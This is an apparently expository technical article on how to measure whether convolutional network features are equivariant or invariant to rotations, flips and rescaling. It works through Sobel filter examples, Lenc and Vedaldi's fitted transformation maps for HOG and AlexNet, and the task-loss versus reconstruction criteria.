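# Measuring equivariance of learned image features to translation and rotation

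## What it means for image features to follow a shift or a rotation

A convolutional neural network computes a label, or some other output, from an image in a series of layers, each of which turns one grid of numbers into another. A layer is equivariant to a shift or rotation if moving the image that way changes the layer's output by a fixed rule, the same for every image, and invariant if the output does not change at all. The standard design of these networks makes them nearly equivariant to shifts but does not guarantee equivariance to rotations, so researchers have to measure how each layer of a trained network responds.

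### Filters, channels and groups

A grey image is a grid of brightness values, and a colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer has a bank of filters, each a small block of weights, often three positions wide and three high. The layer slides each filter across the grid, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. Each filter therefore produces one number per position, and these numbers form a channel. All the channels of a layer together are its feature map, which holds at every position a vector with one entry per channel. (Some papers use "feature map" for a single channel.) The next layer applies its own filters to this stack of channels, usually after a rectifier replaces every negative number with zero. Training sets the weights, so nobody chooses in advance what a channel will respond to.

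Sliding the same filter everywhere is what ties the features to shifts. Write $x(q)$ for the brightness at position $q$ and $\psi$ for the filter. The value of the channel at position $p$ is

$$(x\star\psi)(p)=\sum_q x(q)\,\psi(q-p).$$

Moving the image by $t$ replaces $x(q)$ with $x(q-t)$, and renaming the summation variable gives

$$\sum_q x(q-t)\,\psi(q-p)=\sum_q x(q)\,\psi\big(q-(p-t)\big)=(x\star\psi)(p-t),$$

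which is the old channel moved by $t$. (Image borders and the coarser grids of deeper layers make this only approximately true in practice.) Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, give this derivation and then show where it breaks for rotations. Filtering a rotated image gives the same result as filtering the original with the filter turned the opposite way and then rotating the outcome. Unless the filter looks the same after the turn, that is the output of a different filter.

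Shifts by whole numbers of pixels form a group, which is a set of transformations where applying any two in sequence is equivalent to applying a single member of the set, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form another group, known as C4. C4 is a convenient test case because a quarter turn moves every pixel of a square image exactly onto another pixel, as Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) point out in *Benefit of Structured Representations*. A 45-degree turn lands between pixels, so it requires interpolation, which adds errors unrelated to the network. The orbit of an image is the set of all versions of it that a group produces. Under C4, a photograph of a dog has an orbit of four images, while a blank image has an orbit of one because no turn changes it.

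### One map for every image

Let $\phi(x)$ stand for the features that a layer computes from image $x$, and $gx$ for the image after transformation $g$. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, count the features as equivariant to $g$ when there is a map $M_g$ such that

$$\phi(gx)\approx M_g\,\phi(x)\quad\text{for all images } x.$$

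Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which $M_g$ is the identity. If no map $M_g$ exists, the layer is neither equivariant nor invariant. Equivariance is defined for a particular layer and transformation, so a layer may be equivariant to half turns but not to quarter turns.

Taken literally, the definition asks for very little. Lenc and Vedaldi observe that whenever $\phi$ is invertible, so that one could recover the image from its features, a suitable map always exists:

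$$M_g=\phi\circ g\circ\phi^{-1}.$$

If an image can be recovered from its features, $M_g$ can recover it, transform it, and compute the features again. Suppose, for example, that $\phi$ encrypts the image with a fixed key. Decrypting, rotating and re-encrypting is a valid $M_g$ and is the same for every image, so the encrypted features would count as equivariant to rotation and to any other transformation of the image. The existence of such an $M_g$ shows only that $\phi$ has lost no information.

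Researchers therefore also require $M_g$ to be simple, which usually means linear (a fixed matrix, perhaps with a constant added). Lenc and Vedaldi want a linear map because the next stage is typically a linear classifier or another bank of linear filters, which could absorb a linear change in the features by changing its own weights. The same map must also work for all images. For any single image with nonzero features, some matrix takes $\phi(x)$ to $\phi(gx)$, so a map fitted to one image is no evidence of equivariance. The next section describes how researchers estimate a shared map from data.

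*Steerable CNNs* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) shows that if the features follow every transformation in a group linearly, the maps must also compose as the transformations do, so $M_{gh}=M_gM_h$, at least on the features that images produce. For example, the map for a half turn must equal the map for a quarter turn applied twice.

### Moving positions and mixing channels

Since a feature map has grid positions and, at each of them, a vector of channel values, $M_g$ can act on either. For the group of shifts and rotations, with $F$ for the feature map, the general form in *Steerable CNNs* is, for a rotation $g$ about the centre of the grid,

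$$(M_gF)(p)=\rho(g)\,F(g^{-1}p).$$

The spatial part, $F(g^{-1}p)$, is the vector at the position that $g$ moves to $p$. The channel part is the matrix $\rho(g)$, which then swaps or mixes that vector's entries in the same way at every position.

For the image itself the channel part is trivial, because rotating a picture moves its red, green and blue values without converting one colour into another. Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, explain that moving values is often not enough, using the example of a field of arrows, such as the local direction of motion in a video, where each arrow must move to a new position and also turn. The histogram of oriented gradients, an older feature type, has both parts in a simple form. It divides the image into cells and records how much edge there is at each of several angles in every cell. When the image is mirrored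 left to right, $M_g$ is exactly a permutation because, as Lenc and Vedaldi note, the cells swap left to right and the entries for mirrored angles swap within each cell.

### A worked example: Laplacian and Sobel filters

Three hand-designed filters from image processing are enough to show the main cases:

$$L=\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\1&-4&1\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix},\quad
S_x=\begin{bmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{bmatrix},\quad
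S_y=\begin{bmatrix}1&2&1\\0&0&0\\-1&-2&-1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The Laplacian $L$ compares a pixel with its four neighbours. The horizontal Sobel filter $S_x$ measures how fast brightness increases to the right (so it responds to vertical edges, confusingly), and the vertical one, $S_y$, measures how fast it increases upwards. Take a 3 by 3 patch that is 0 except for a column of 1s along its right side, and rotate it counterclockwise. The responses at its centre are:

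| Turn | Bright side | $L$ | $S_x$ | $S_y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | right | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 90° | top | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 180° | left | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| 270° | bottom | 1 | 0 | −4 |

The Laplacian is the easy case because a quarter turn leaves the filter unchanged. Rotating the image by a quarter turn therefore only rotates the channel. The spatial part of $M_g$ performs this rotation, and the channel part is the number 1.

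If the layer uses $S_x$ alone, a half turn of the image rotates the output and reverses its sign, because turning the filter by 180 degrees negates it. This change is a linear map. For a quarter turn, no map, linear or otherwise, takes the old output to the new one, because two images can have the same output before the turn and different outputs after it. A blank image and an image of horizontal stripes both give zero everywhere away from the borders, since brightness never changes from left to right. After a 90-degree rotation, the blank image still gives zero, but the stripes are vertical and give strong responses. $M_g$ would therefore need two different outputs for the same input. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* gives the general principle that if a layer is equivariant, images with equal features must still have equal features after the transformation.

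Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, ran all 65,536 possible black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels through the Laplacian and Sobel filters. They coarsened the outputs and scored how well those for the original and rotated images determine each other, with 1 meaning perfectly. The Laplacian scored 1 at every rotation, while the Sobel filter scored 1 at 180 degrees and about 0.20 at 90 and 270 degrees.

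Putting $S_y$ beside $S_x$ repairs the failure. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two channels, and $a'$ and $b'$ the channels for the image after a counterclockwise quarter turn. Once the grid positions have moved, the values at each position satisfy

$$\begin{bmatrix}a'\\b'\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}a\\b\end{bmatrix}.$$

This is the ordinary matrix for rotating an arrow by 90 degrees, because $(a,b)$ is an arrow that points towards increasing brightness. In the table it takes $(4,0)$ to $(0,4)$. Its square is minus the identity, which is the earlier sign reversal at 180 degrees. So two channels can be equivariant together when neither is equivariant alone, and a test that rotates each channel and compares it only with itself would miss this. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this limitation of their channel-by-channel score in *In What Ways Are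 Deep Neural Networks Invariant*.

Applying a rectifier to the pair turns the response of −4 into 0, so a patch that is bright on the left becomes indistinguishable from a blank one. Using four filters, $S_x$, $S_y$ and their negatives, one for each direction of increasing brightness, fixes this. After the rectifier, the original patch gives $(4,0,0,0)$ and the rotated patch gives $(0,4,0,0)$. The channel part is now a cyclic permutation of the four channels. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes an arrangement of this kind that arose through training alone. It consists of ten detectors for curves at different angles, and rotating the image approximately reorders them.

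### Two strengths of invariance

The Laplacian channel also shows that "invariant" can have two meanings. Its output changes when the image is rotated, so it is not invariant in the strict sense. But it is invariant in a weaker sense, because rotating the output grid back recovers the original values. Lenc and Vedaldi use the weaker sense when they count a network's invariant channels. They first move the grid positions to match the transformation, then test whether the channel's values for the original image predict its values for the transformed one.

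The two kinds of invariance destroy quite different amounts of information. If the strength of the brightness change, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, is used as a new channel, it equals 4 in every row of the table. The channel no longer indicates which side is bright, but it still indicates where in the image the edge lies. Averaging it over all positions gives a single number that is invariant in the strict sense, but this also removes the edge's location. A layer can therefore still hold a detailed map of where things are when most of its channels are reported as "invariant to rotation".

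### Why pose matters to the layers that follow

A feature's pose is its position and orientation. An equivariant layer preserves the pose in a form that the next layer can use, while an invariant layer discards it. Cohen and Welling argue for equivariance because later layers need the pose to determine whether parts are in the right arrangement. For example, short strokes laid end to end in a ring form a circle, but turning each stroke 90 degrees in place produces a burst of rays. A layer that recorded only the presence of a stroke at each place would give identical features for both images, so no later computation on those features could distinguish them.

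Kvinge and colleagues prove more generally that if an early part of a network is exactly invariant, everything computed from it is invariant too. The converse doesn't hold. A network's final answer can be invariant when its early layers are not, so we learn almost nothing about a classifier's individual layers from seeing it give the same label to an upright and a sideways cat. A large change in a layer's features also doesn't show that pose has been lost. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, distinguish features that no longer contain the geometric information from features that contain it in rearranged form. Under a quarter turn, the features from $S_x$ alone and from the Sobel pair both change a great deal, but $S_x$ alone loses the information, while the pair keeps it in rearranged form.

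Hölzl and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network constrained to be equivariant to quarter turns (the group C4) loses when it discards orientation. The network's final features are four vectors, one per orientation, and a quarter turn of the image permutes them cyclically. They trained two versions from scratch on nine image collections. The version whose classifier received all four vectors was on average 4.97 percentage points more accurate than the one whose classifier received a rotation-invariant summary of them. The gap was nearly 11 points on photographs of scenes and 0.6 on microscope slides of tissue, which have no right way up. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from photographs usually being upright, which makes orientation a clue to their content.

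They also replaced the separate weights for the four orientations in trained classifiers with their average. Accuracy fell by 9.19 points for networks trained from scratch and by 4.90 for networks first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They did not retrain the classifiers afterwards, so the drop measures how much the classifiers relied on orientation, which may be more than the task requires. After training on ImageNet, an ordinary network without the constraint was 2.84 points more accurate than the constrained one, so good accuracy evidently does not require orientation to be kept in four labelled slots. Accuracy cannot show whether an ordinary network keeps orientation in some other arrangement. That requires finding $M_g$ from the features themselves.

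## Fitting a map in feature space that reproduces an image transformation

For hand-designed features it is sometimes possible to write $M_g$ down. The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) follows a known recipe, and VLFeat's *HOG features*, a manual page for a computer vision library, documents a function that returns the exact permutation for a left-right flip. Nobody wrote a recipe for the channels of a trained network, so there the map has to come from examples. Lenc and Vedaldi treat the search as a regression problem, in which the features of the original image serve to predict the features of the transformed one. For a single transformation $g$, say a turn of 45 degrees, the procedure is:

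1. Draw ordinary photographs $x_1,\dots,x_n$.
2. Apply $g$ to each of them.
3. Compute the features of both versions, which gives $n$ pairs $\phi(x_i),\ \phi(gx_i)$.
4. Find the matrix $A_g$ and the constant vector $b_g$ that bring $A_g\phi(x_i)+b_g$ closest to $\phi(gx_i)$ across all the pairs.
5. Take photographs that played no part in the fit and measure how far the predictions miss.

The evidence for equivariance comes from the last step, because a matrix with enough free coefficients can fit one training image or a thousand even if the features are not equivariant.

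### The regression objective

Step 4 amounts to minimising

$$E(A_g,b_g)=\lambda\,R(A_g)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\phi(gx_i),\;A_g\phi(x_i)+b_g\big).$$

The loss $\ell$ measures the distance between the true and predicted features of the transformed image, and its average over the $n$ pairs is the reconstruction error. The regulariser $R$ is a penalty that depends only on the matrix, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

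A map that multiplies the features by a matrix and adds a constant vector is affine. Affine maps include every permutation, since a permutation is a matrix with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Flipping an image permutes its HOG features, so the regression can fit that map.

The choice of $\ell$ depends on the features. Squared distance is the usual one. HOG values are histogram counts, and for these Lenc and Vedaldi score the predictions by the Hellinger distance,

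$$\Big(\sum_j(\sqrt{a_j}-\sqrt{b_j})^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two histograms. The square roots stop the fullest bins from dominating: a change from 9 to 16 counts the same as a change from 0 to 1.

### Why plain least squares fails

HOG is a good first test because some of the answers are known beforehand. It divides the image into cells, usually 8 by 8 pixels, and computes a histogram of edge angles in each. It then normalises the histograms over small overlapping groups of cells to make them less sensitive to lighting. Most versions use nine angle bins of 20 degrees each, which cover only 180 degrees because an edge looks the same after a half turn. Rotating the image by 180 degrees therefore moves the cells but leaves each angle in its bin, so a permutation of the features reproduces the rotation exactly. Rotating it by 90 degrees shifts the angles by four and a half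 bins, which no permutation can reproduce exactly.

Lenc and Vedaldi fitted maps on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet and tested them on 1,000 others. They predicted a block of 5 by 5 cells from the surrounding block of 9 by 9, so that the input would include the content of the rotated block. Even with blocks this small, they estimated that $A_g$ has about a million coefficients.

Each row of the matrix predicts one output value, so we can count the unknowns row by row. With VLFeat's default version of HOG, which stores 31 values per cell, a row has $9\times9\times31=2{,}511$ coefficients, but a thousand photographs provide only a thousand equations. The whole matrix would then have closer to two million coefficients than one million, but the imbalance is similar for other versions of HOG. When unknowns outnumber equations, infinitely many rows can fit the training data perfectly, but nearly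 all of them predict poorly on new images, and least squares did overfit badly in the experiment.

The standard remedy is ridge regression, in which $R$ is the sum of the squared coefficients, $\|A_g\|_F^2$. It did much better than least squares, but Lenc and Vedaldi still found it inadequate. It suits this problem poorly because it spreads weight over similar inputs even when the true map copies one input to one output. Suppose that two neighbouring HOG values are almost always equal and that the right prediction is a copy of the first. A weight of 1 on the first value adds $1^2=1$ to $R$. Weights of ½ on both add only $¼+¼=½$ and predict nearly as well, so ridge regression splits the weight between the two values.

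### Limiting each row to a few inputs

The first remedy that worked was a cap on the number of inputs that any output may use:

$$R_k(A)=\begin{cases}+\infty & \text{if some row of } A \text{ has more than } k \text{ non-zero entries,}\\ \|A\|_F^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The infinite penalty rules out such matrices, leaving ridge regression over the rest. Lenc and Vedaldi choose the inputs for each row by forward selection, a greedy method that starts with an empty row and adds one useful input at a time until the row has $k$ inputs. Finding the best five inputs out of 2,511 by brute force would require comparing more than 800 trillion combinations for every row.

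They compared the methods on rotations from 0 to 180 degrees and on enlargements and reductions by up to a factor of $\sqrt2$, with $k$ set to 1, 5 or 25. Forward selection easily beat ridge regression, and $k=5$ gave the best result, with 0.2% of the coefficients non-zero. As expected, the error was smallest for transformations close to the identity, but with forward selection it stayed low over the whole range. It is plausible that five inputs beat one for a 45-degree rotation, because each rotated cell overlaps several of the old cells and an edge angle falls between two of the old bins.

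For a 180-degree rotation, the correct map is known to be an exact permutation. Forward selection found it with zero error, but least squares and ridge regression did not, although both could have returned that matrix.

### Limiting where the inputs may lie

Forward selection still has to search the whole array for every output value, which is slow. Most of that search is unnecessary, because the rotation itself determines where in the original image the content of each output cell came from. Let $c(u)$ be the pixel at the centre of the image region that feeds grid site $u$. The content now at $u$ was previously at the pixel $g^{-1}(c(u))$, which corresponds to the grid position

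$$c^{-1}\big(g^{-1}(c(u))\big).$$

When the image is transformed, site $u$ takes its content from a point called its back-projected position, which often falls between sites. For a counterclockwise turn of 45 degrees, for example, the cell two places to the right of the centre takes its content from a point 1.41 places to the right and 1.41 below. The second constraint in Lenc and Vedaldi's method therefore allows only the $m\times m$ sites nearest to the back-projected position as inputs for $u$, and all other entries in $u$'s row of the map must be zero. The method combines this constraint with the cap of $k$ nonzero entries per row.

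The test used a larger array of 15 by 15 cells and a rotation of 45 degrees. For neighbourhoods of up to 3 by 3 cells, least squares, ridge regression and forward selection did almost equally well. This may be because a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, at 31 values per cell, leaves 279 unknowns per row, compared with 6,975 for the full array, so the thousand photographs now supply more equations than unknowns. Forward selection with $k=5$ and $m=3$ gave the lowest error.

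The time needed to fit the map also fell, as these figures in seconds for $k=5$ show:

| Neighbourhood | 3×3 cells | 5×5 cells | 7×7 cells | 9×9 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.67 | 12.21 | 82.49 | 281.18 |
| $m=5$ | 1.83 | 7.46 | 17.96 | 30.93 |
| $m=3$ | 1.23 | 3.90 | 7.81 | 13.04 |
| $m=1$ | 0.97 | 2.06 | 3.47 | 5.91 |

Going from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 cells multiplies the number of outputs by nine. With $m=3$, the time grew about elevenfold, roughly in proportion to the number of outputs, while without a limit it grew 168-fold.

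### Whether the mapped features remain useful

The remaining error may matter even when the Hellinger distance is low. Lenc and Vedaldi first checked this by eye, using HOGgle, which turns HOG features back into a picture. For a 45-degree rotation and for scalings by $\sqrt2$ in both directions, the picture from the mapped features was nearly identical to the one from the true features of the transformed image.

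Next they trained a linear classifier to tell cat faces from dog faces, on 400 images described by 15 by 15 HOG cells. The classifier computes a weighted sum $\langle w,\phi(x)\rangle$ and decides by its value. They then rotated or rescaled 1,000 test images by increasing amounts, which can be written as applying $g^{-1}$, and corrected the features with the fitted map before classifying, so that the score became

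$$\langle w,\;M_g\,\phi(g^{-1}x)\rangle.$$

The classifier soon failed without the correction, especially under rotation, but with it performed nearly as well as on the untouched images at every angle and scale. The test is demanding because cats and dogs differ in fine detail. However, a linear classifier uses only one weighted sum of the features, so the test misses errors in $M_g$ that cancel in that sum.

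A further experiment made the map do useful work. The task was to estimate how far a cat's head is tilted in a photograph. The direct method rotates the image to each candidate angle, computes HOG again and keeps the angle with the highest score. With fitted maps one computes HOG once and applies $M_g$ for each candidate, or, cheaper still, applies the transposed map to the classifier's weights in advance. Lenc and Vedaldi fitted these maps on general photographs without cats, so any success would also show that the maps carry over to new subject matter. They trained on 300 examples and tested on another 300:

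| Test photographs | Always the same answer | Direct method | Fitted maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| As taken, mostly upright | 23.8° | 14.9° | 17.0° |
| Randomly rotated | 86.9° | 18.9° | 19.1° |

The figures are average errors in degrees. On randomly rotated photographs, where the head can point in any direction, the fitted maps added only 0.2 degrees of error. They took 0.8 milliseconds per transformation, compared with 18.2 for the direct method.

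### From a matrix to a transformation layer

The HOG maps have separate coefficients for every output cell. For convolutional features and affine image warps (any combination of rotations, scalings, shears, flips and shifts), most of these coefficients are redundant. The same small set of weights should work at every location because, as Lenc and Vedaldi note, an affine warp acts uniformly over the image.

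Write $T_t$ for a shift by $t$. An affine warp satisfies $g(q+t)=g(q)+Lt$ for a fixed matrix $L$, which for a rotation is the ordinary rotation matrix. Shifting a picture by $t$ and then warping it gives the same result as warping it first and then shifting it by $Lt$, so $gT_t=T_{Lt}\,g$. If the features follow shifts, as convolutional features approximately do, then

$$M_gT_t\,\phi(x)=\phi(gT_tx)=\phi(T_{Lt}\,gx)=T_{Lt}M_g\,\phi(x).$$

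Now let $P_g$ be the operation that only moves each grid site to its new place and leaves the channels alone. It obeys the same rule, $P_gT_t=T_{Lt}P_g$. Let $N=M_gP_g^{-1}$ be whatever $M_g$ does beyond moving sites. From the two rules,

$$N\,T_{Lt}=M_gT_tP_g^{-1}=T_{Lt}M_gP_g^{-1}=T_{Lt}\,N.$$

So $N$ commutes with shifts. A linear map that commutes with shifts applies the same weights at every position, which makes it a convolution. The argument fails at the first step for a fisheye distortion, because the distortion stretches different parts of the picture differently and has no single $L$.

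This gives the transformation layer, which Lenc and Vedaldi insert into the trained network:

$$M_g\,\phi(x)=F_g*\big(P_g\,\phi(x)\big)+b_g.$$

$P_g$ is the spatial part, and $F_g$ is a bank of filters, one for each of the $D$ output channels. Each filter has size $m\times m\times D$, so it covers all the channels in a small neighbourhood, and $b_g$ adds one constant per channel. When $m=1$, the filters form a single $D\times D$ matrix, the channel part $\rho(g)$, which is applied at every position. For the pair of Sobel filters under a quarter turn, $P_g$ rotates the grid and the two $1\times 1$ filters are the rows $(0,-1)$ and $(1,0)$. Larger filters can also interpolate between neighbouring positions.

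Lenc and Vedaldi tried most of their methods on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose third convolutional layer has 384 channels on a 13 by 13 grid. An unrestricted matrix for that layer would have about 4.2 billion coefficients, while a transformation layer with $m=3$ has about 1.3 million. Sharing filters across the grid also provides more training data per photograph, because each of the 169 grid positions is a training example.

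The derivation assumes that $P_g$ moves every site exactly onto a site. This holds for flips and quarter turns of a square grid, but not for a turn of 45 degrees, which takes the site $(2,0)$ to $(1.41,1.41)$ and the site $(1,0)$ to $(0.71,0.71)$. The first version of the method rounds to the nearest site, and both of these round to $(1,1)$, so the move is no longer a permutation. Neighbouring sites in AlexNet's deeper convolutional layers are 16 image pixels apart, so rounding $(1.41,1.41)$ to $(1,1)$ misplaces the value by about 9 pixels. In the later journal version, Lenc and Vedaldi use bilinear interpolation, which shares each value among the four surrounding sites according to how close they are. Here $(1,1)$ receives a weight of 0.34, its two neighbours 0.24 each and $(2,2)$ 0.17. This places the value correctly on average but blurs it. They suggest that refining the grid before moving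 the sites, and then letting the filters vary with position, would be more accurate.

In his doctoral thesis, *Representation of spatial transformations in deep neural networks*, Lenc (2018) initializes the filters to the identity, so before training the layer only moves grid sites. If a network's channels were all invariant in the weaker sense, this starting point would already be correct. Any departure from it during training is evidence that the transformation exchanges or mixes channels.

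### Judging the map by the network's own classifications

For a network, the reconstruction error has an awkward property. It counts errors in every channel, whether or not the later layers use that channel, and channels with a large range of values dominate the sum. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore propose a second criterion, the task loss. Split the network into the layers up to the features, $\phi$, and the remaining layers, $h$, so that $h(\phi(x))$ is its usual output. If $y_i$ is the correct label of photograph $x_i$, the objective becomes

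$$E(F_g,b_g)=\lambda\,R(F_g)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\Big(y_i,\;h\big(F_g*(P_g\,\phi(g^{-1}x_i))+b_g\big)\Big),$$

where $\ell$ is now the classification loss on which the network originally trained. Only $F_g$ and $b_g$ change during the fit, while $\phi$ and $h$ stay frozen.

The image enters as $g^{-1}x_i$ because the remaining layers were trained only on features of upright photographs. If $g$ is a counterclockwise quarter turn, the network receives the photograph turned clockwise, and $M_g$ has to turn the features back. Since $x=g(g^{-1}x)$, a correct map gives $M_g\phi(g^{-1}x)\approx\phi(x)$, which $h$ can then classify as usual. The network's error on upright photographs is the best one could hope for with the map, and its error on turned photographs without any map is the baseline for measuring improvement.

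One can also train a transformation layer $M_g$ to reduce the reconstruction error, using two frozen copies of the network. One copy computes $\phi(x)$, the other computes $M_g\phi(g^{-1}x)$, and training reduces the squared distance between them. This allows the outputs to be compared after the rectifier, so the map need not match exact negative values, which the rectifier sets to zero. The map is applied before the rectifier, directly after the linear filters. Lenc and Vedaldi found it harder to fit the map after the rectifier, where no features are negative.

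The two criteria disagree in AlexNet's deeper layers. Lenc and Vedaldi take this as a reason to prefer the task loss there and to treat squared distance as a stand-in for it. Later work on model stitching, a closely related tool, gives reason to prefer squared distance instead. Model stitching joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a fitted affine map. For convolutional networks, the map is a transformation layer with $m=1$ that moves no sites, except to resize a grid when the sizes differ.

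Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested whether stitching identifies each layer of a network as most similar to itself, as any measure of similarity should. They trained ten convolutional networks (ResNet-18) and ten small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, to sort small photographs into ten classes. Within each network, they stitched every layer to itself and to every other layer. With maps fitted by reconstruction error, the most similar layer was always the layer itself. With maps fitted by task loss, this was true in only 64% of cases for the convolutional networks and 24% for the transformers. The maps fitted by task loss had started from the reconstruction solution, so the failure arose while they trained on the labels.

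Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to features that no real image would produce at that layer but that the remaining layers still classify correctly. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* reports a more extreme case, in which clustered random noise was successfully stitched into networks trained on ImageNet or on handwritten digits, even though noise has no visual content for a map to preserve.

Neither work rotated any images, so it is an inference that $M_g$ could have the same fault. A map fitted by task loss on sideways photographs only has to produce features that $h$ classifies correctly, and these need not resemble $\phi(x)$. A low task loss therefore shows that a simple linear step can recover what the classifier needs from the features of a turned image, but the definition of equivariance requires a low reconstruction error on new images. The safest course is to fit by one criterion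 and report both, as Lenc and Vedaldi do for AlexNet.

A third option is to turn the mapped features back into an image, as HOGgle does. *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?* (2026) extends the regression question from warps to image manipulations in general, and treats the decoded image as the most reliable way to judge the result. Because the decoder might correct faulty features or degrade good ones, the evaluation also checks how it responds to random perturbations of the features.

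*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) lists as drawbacks of fitting a map that the method handles only affine maps, needs an optimisation and gives results that are not simple to interpret. The first two drawbacks matter most when a fit fails. Success on new images establishes that a simple shared map exists, at least for images of that kind, but a poor fit may only mean that the map is not affine, that $m$ was too small, that there were too few photographs or that the optimisation went badly. For the half turn of HOG, two of the three regression methods failed to find a map even though an exact permutation existed.

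## What fitted maps showed about AlexNet, layer by layer

Lenc and Vedaldi tested AlexNet's five convolutional layers, Conv1 to Conv5, one at a time. In each test they put a transformation layer after the linear filters and fitted it by minimizing the task loss on transformed photographs. They measured success by top-1 error, the share of ImageNet validation photographs for which the network's top-ranked label out of 1,000 is wrong.

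### Classification error with and without a map

The unmodified network had a top-1 error of 0.43 on photographs as taken. Turning the photographs by 90 degrees raised it to 0.75, and a fitted map removed much of the damage at every layer:

| Map inserted after | Grid, channels | Quarter turn | Vertical flip | Horizontal flip | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | – | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
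| Conv1 | 55×55, 96 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Conv2 | 27×27, 256 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Conv3 | 13×13, 384 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Conv4 | 13×13, 384 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Conv5 | 13×13, 256 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The quarter turn added 0.32 to the error. A map at Conv1 reduced the error by 0.31, and a map at Conv5 reduced it by 0.22, or about two thirds of the increase.

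No rectifier comes before the Conv1 filters, so their outputs are linear in the image. A suitable map therefore exists whenever each filter, once rotated, is close to a weighted sum of the filters in the bank. Conv1's 96 filters include edges at many angles, so they plausibly meet this condition, which would explain the result at this layer.

Lenc and Vedaldi attribute the rise with depth to specialisation. Deeper channels respond to more specific content, and AlexNet was not trained on sideways photographs, so a perfect map may not exist there. Suppose a Conv5 channel responds to upright faces. When the photograph is sideways, the map has to compute that channel's value from the other channels' responses to a sideways face. If none of them responds to it, they provide no information about the value.

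They also tried rotations between 0 and 90 degrees, which were slightly harder to undo than a 90-degree rotation. They suspect that interpolation and the image borders cause the extra difficulty, rather than the features.

By contrast, AlexNet hardly needed a map for horizontal flips. Training had already made its output insensitive to them, because mirrored scenes are common in photographs and randomly flipping images is a standard way to enlarge a training set.

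### Which channels are invariant

These errors do not reveal whether a map only moves grid positions or also mixes channels. For that, Lenc and Vedaldi examined the fitted filters. With $1\times1$ filters, row $i$ of the channel matrix holds the weights that combine the old channels into new channel $i$, and its diagonal entry is the weight on channel $i$ itself. They scored each channel by

$$s_i=\frac{\|r_i\|}{\|r_i\text{ without its diagonal entry}\|},$$

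where $r_i$ is the row and $\|\cdot\|$ its Euclidean length. A row with weight 0.9 on its own channel and 0.3 and 0.1 on two others scores about 3. A row that takes everything from other channels, like those of the Sobel pair under a quarter turn, scores 1, the lowest possible value. If a channel depends only on itself, the denominator is zero and the score is infinite.

Trained weights are almost never exactly zero, so some cut-off is necessary. Lenc and Vedaldi ranked the rows by score and replaced the top $p$ with rows of the identity matrix, up to scale, so that these channels moved with the grid but no longer received anything from the others. They then classified the validation photographs again. The largest $p$ that worsened performance by no more than 5% relative to the full map was their count of approximately invariant channels:

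| Layer | Quarter turn | Vertical flip | Horizontal flip | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 44% | 55% | 54% | 99% |
| Conv2 | 11% | 18% | 51% | 27% |
| Conv3 | 31% | 34% | 62% | 77% |
| Conv4 | 26% | 32% | 89% | 98% |
| Conv5 | 22% | 18% | 99.6% | 98% |

At Conv5, 255 of the 256 channels passed for horizontal flips, but only 56 passed for quarter turns. So in every layer, most channels had to exchange values when the picture turned. Since the map still restored much of the accuracy, AlexNet appears to encode orientation in the relations between channels, as the Sobel pair does.

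The share for quarter turns fell from 44% at Conv1 to 11% at Conv2, so invariance did not grow steadily with depth. Lenc and Vedaldi point to the pooling step between the two layers, which keeps the largest value in each small window and can treat a picture and its turned copy differently. The filters may also contribute. A detector for a round patch of colour looks the same after a quarter turn, and such detectors are common in first layers.

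The percentages are hard to compare across layers because they depend on the test. Whether a replacement is acceptable depends on the classifier, so a channel that the later layers barely use can pass even if it is strongly oriented. The standard also loosens with depth, because the comparison is with the fitted map, and the map at Conv5 already had an error of 0.53. The score also ignores signs. A filter that gives positive values for vertical lines and equally large negative values for horizontal lines changes sign under a quarter turn, yet its score is infinite. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* cites only one later work that used this kind of measure to evaluate networks.

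### The puzzle over rescaling

In Lenc and Vedaldi's results, a fitted map cut the error for rescaling from 0.61 to between 0.45 and 0.50, depending on the layer. For horizontal flips, it was no better than leaving the features unchanged. However, they write that it was no better for both transformations, and the later journal version repeats this claim.

Perhaps they meant that the channels could stay unchanged while the positions moved. That would fit Conv1, Conv4 and Conv5, where at least 98% of the channels passed the invariance test, but not Conv2, where only 27% did. AlexNet was certainly not invariant to rescaling in the strict sense. (They also describe the rescaling as "by half", while the tables give a factor of $2^{-1/2}$, which halves the picture's area but not its width.)

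### Two larger networks

In the journal version, Lenc and Vedaldi plot the errors instead of tabulating them and add VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which are more accurate than AlexNet, with top-1 errors of 0.285 and 0.246 on ordinary photographs. They also test pooling layers and, for AlexNet and VGG-16, two of the fully connected layers near the end, which have no grid.

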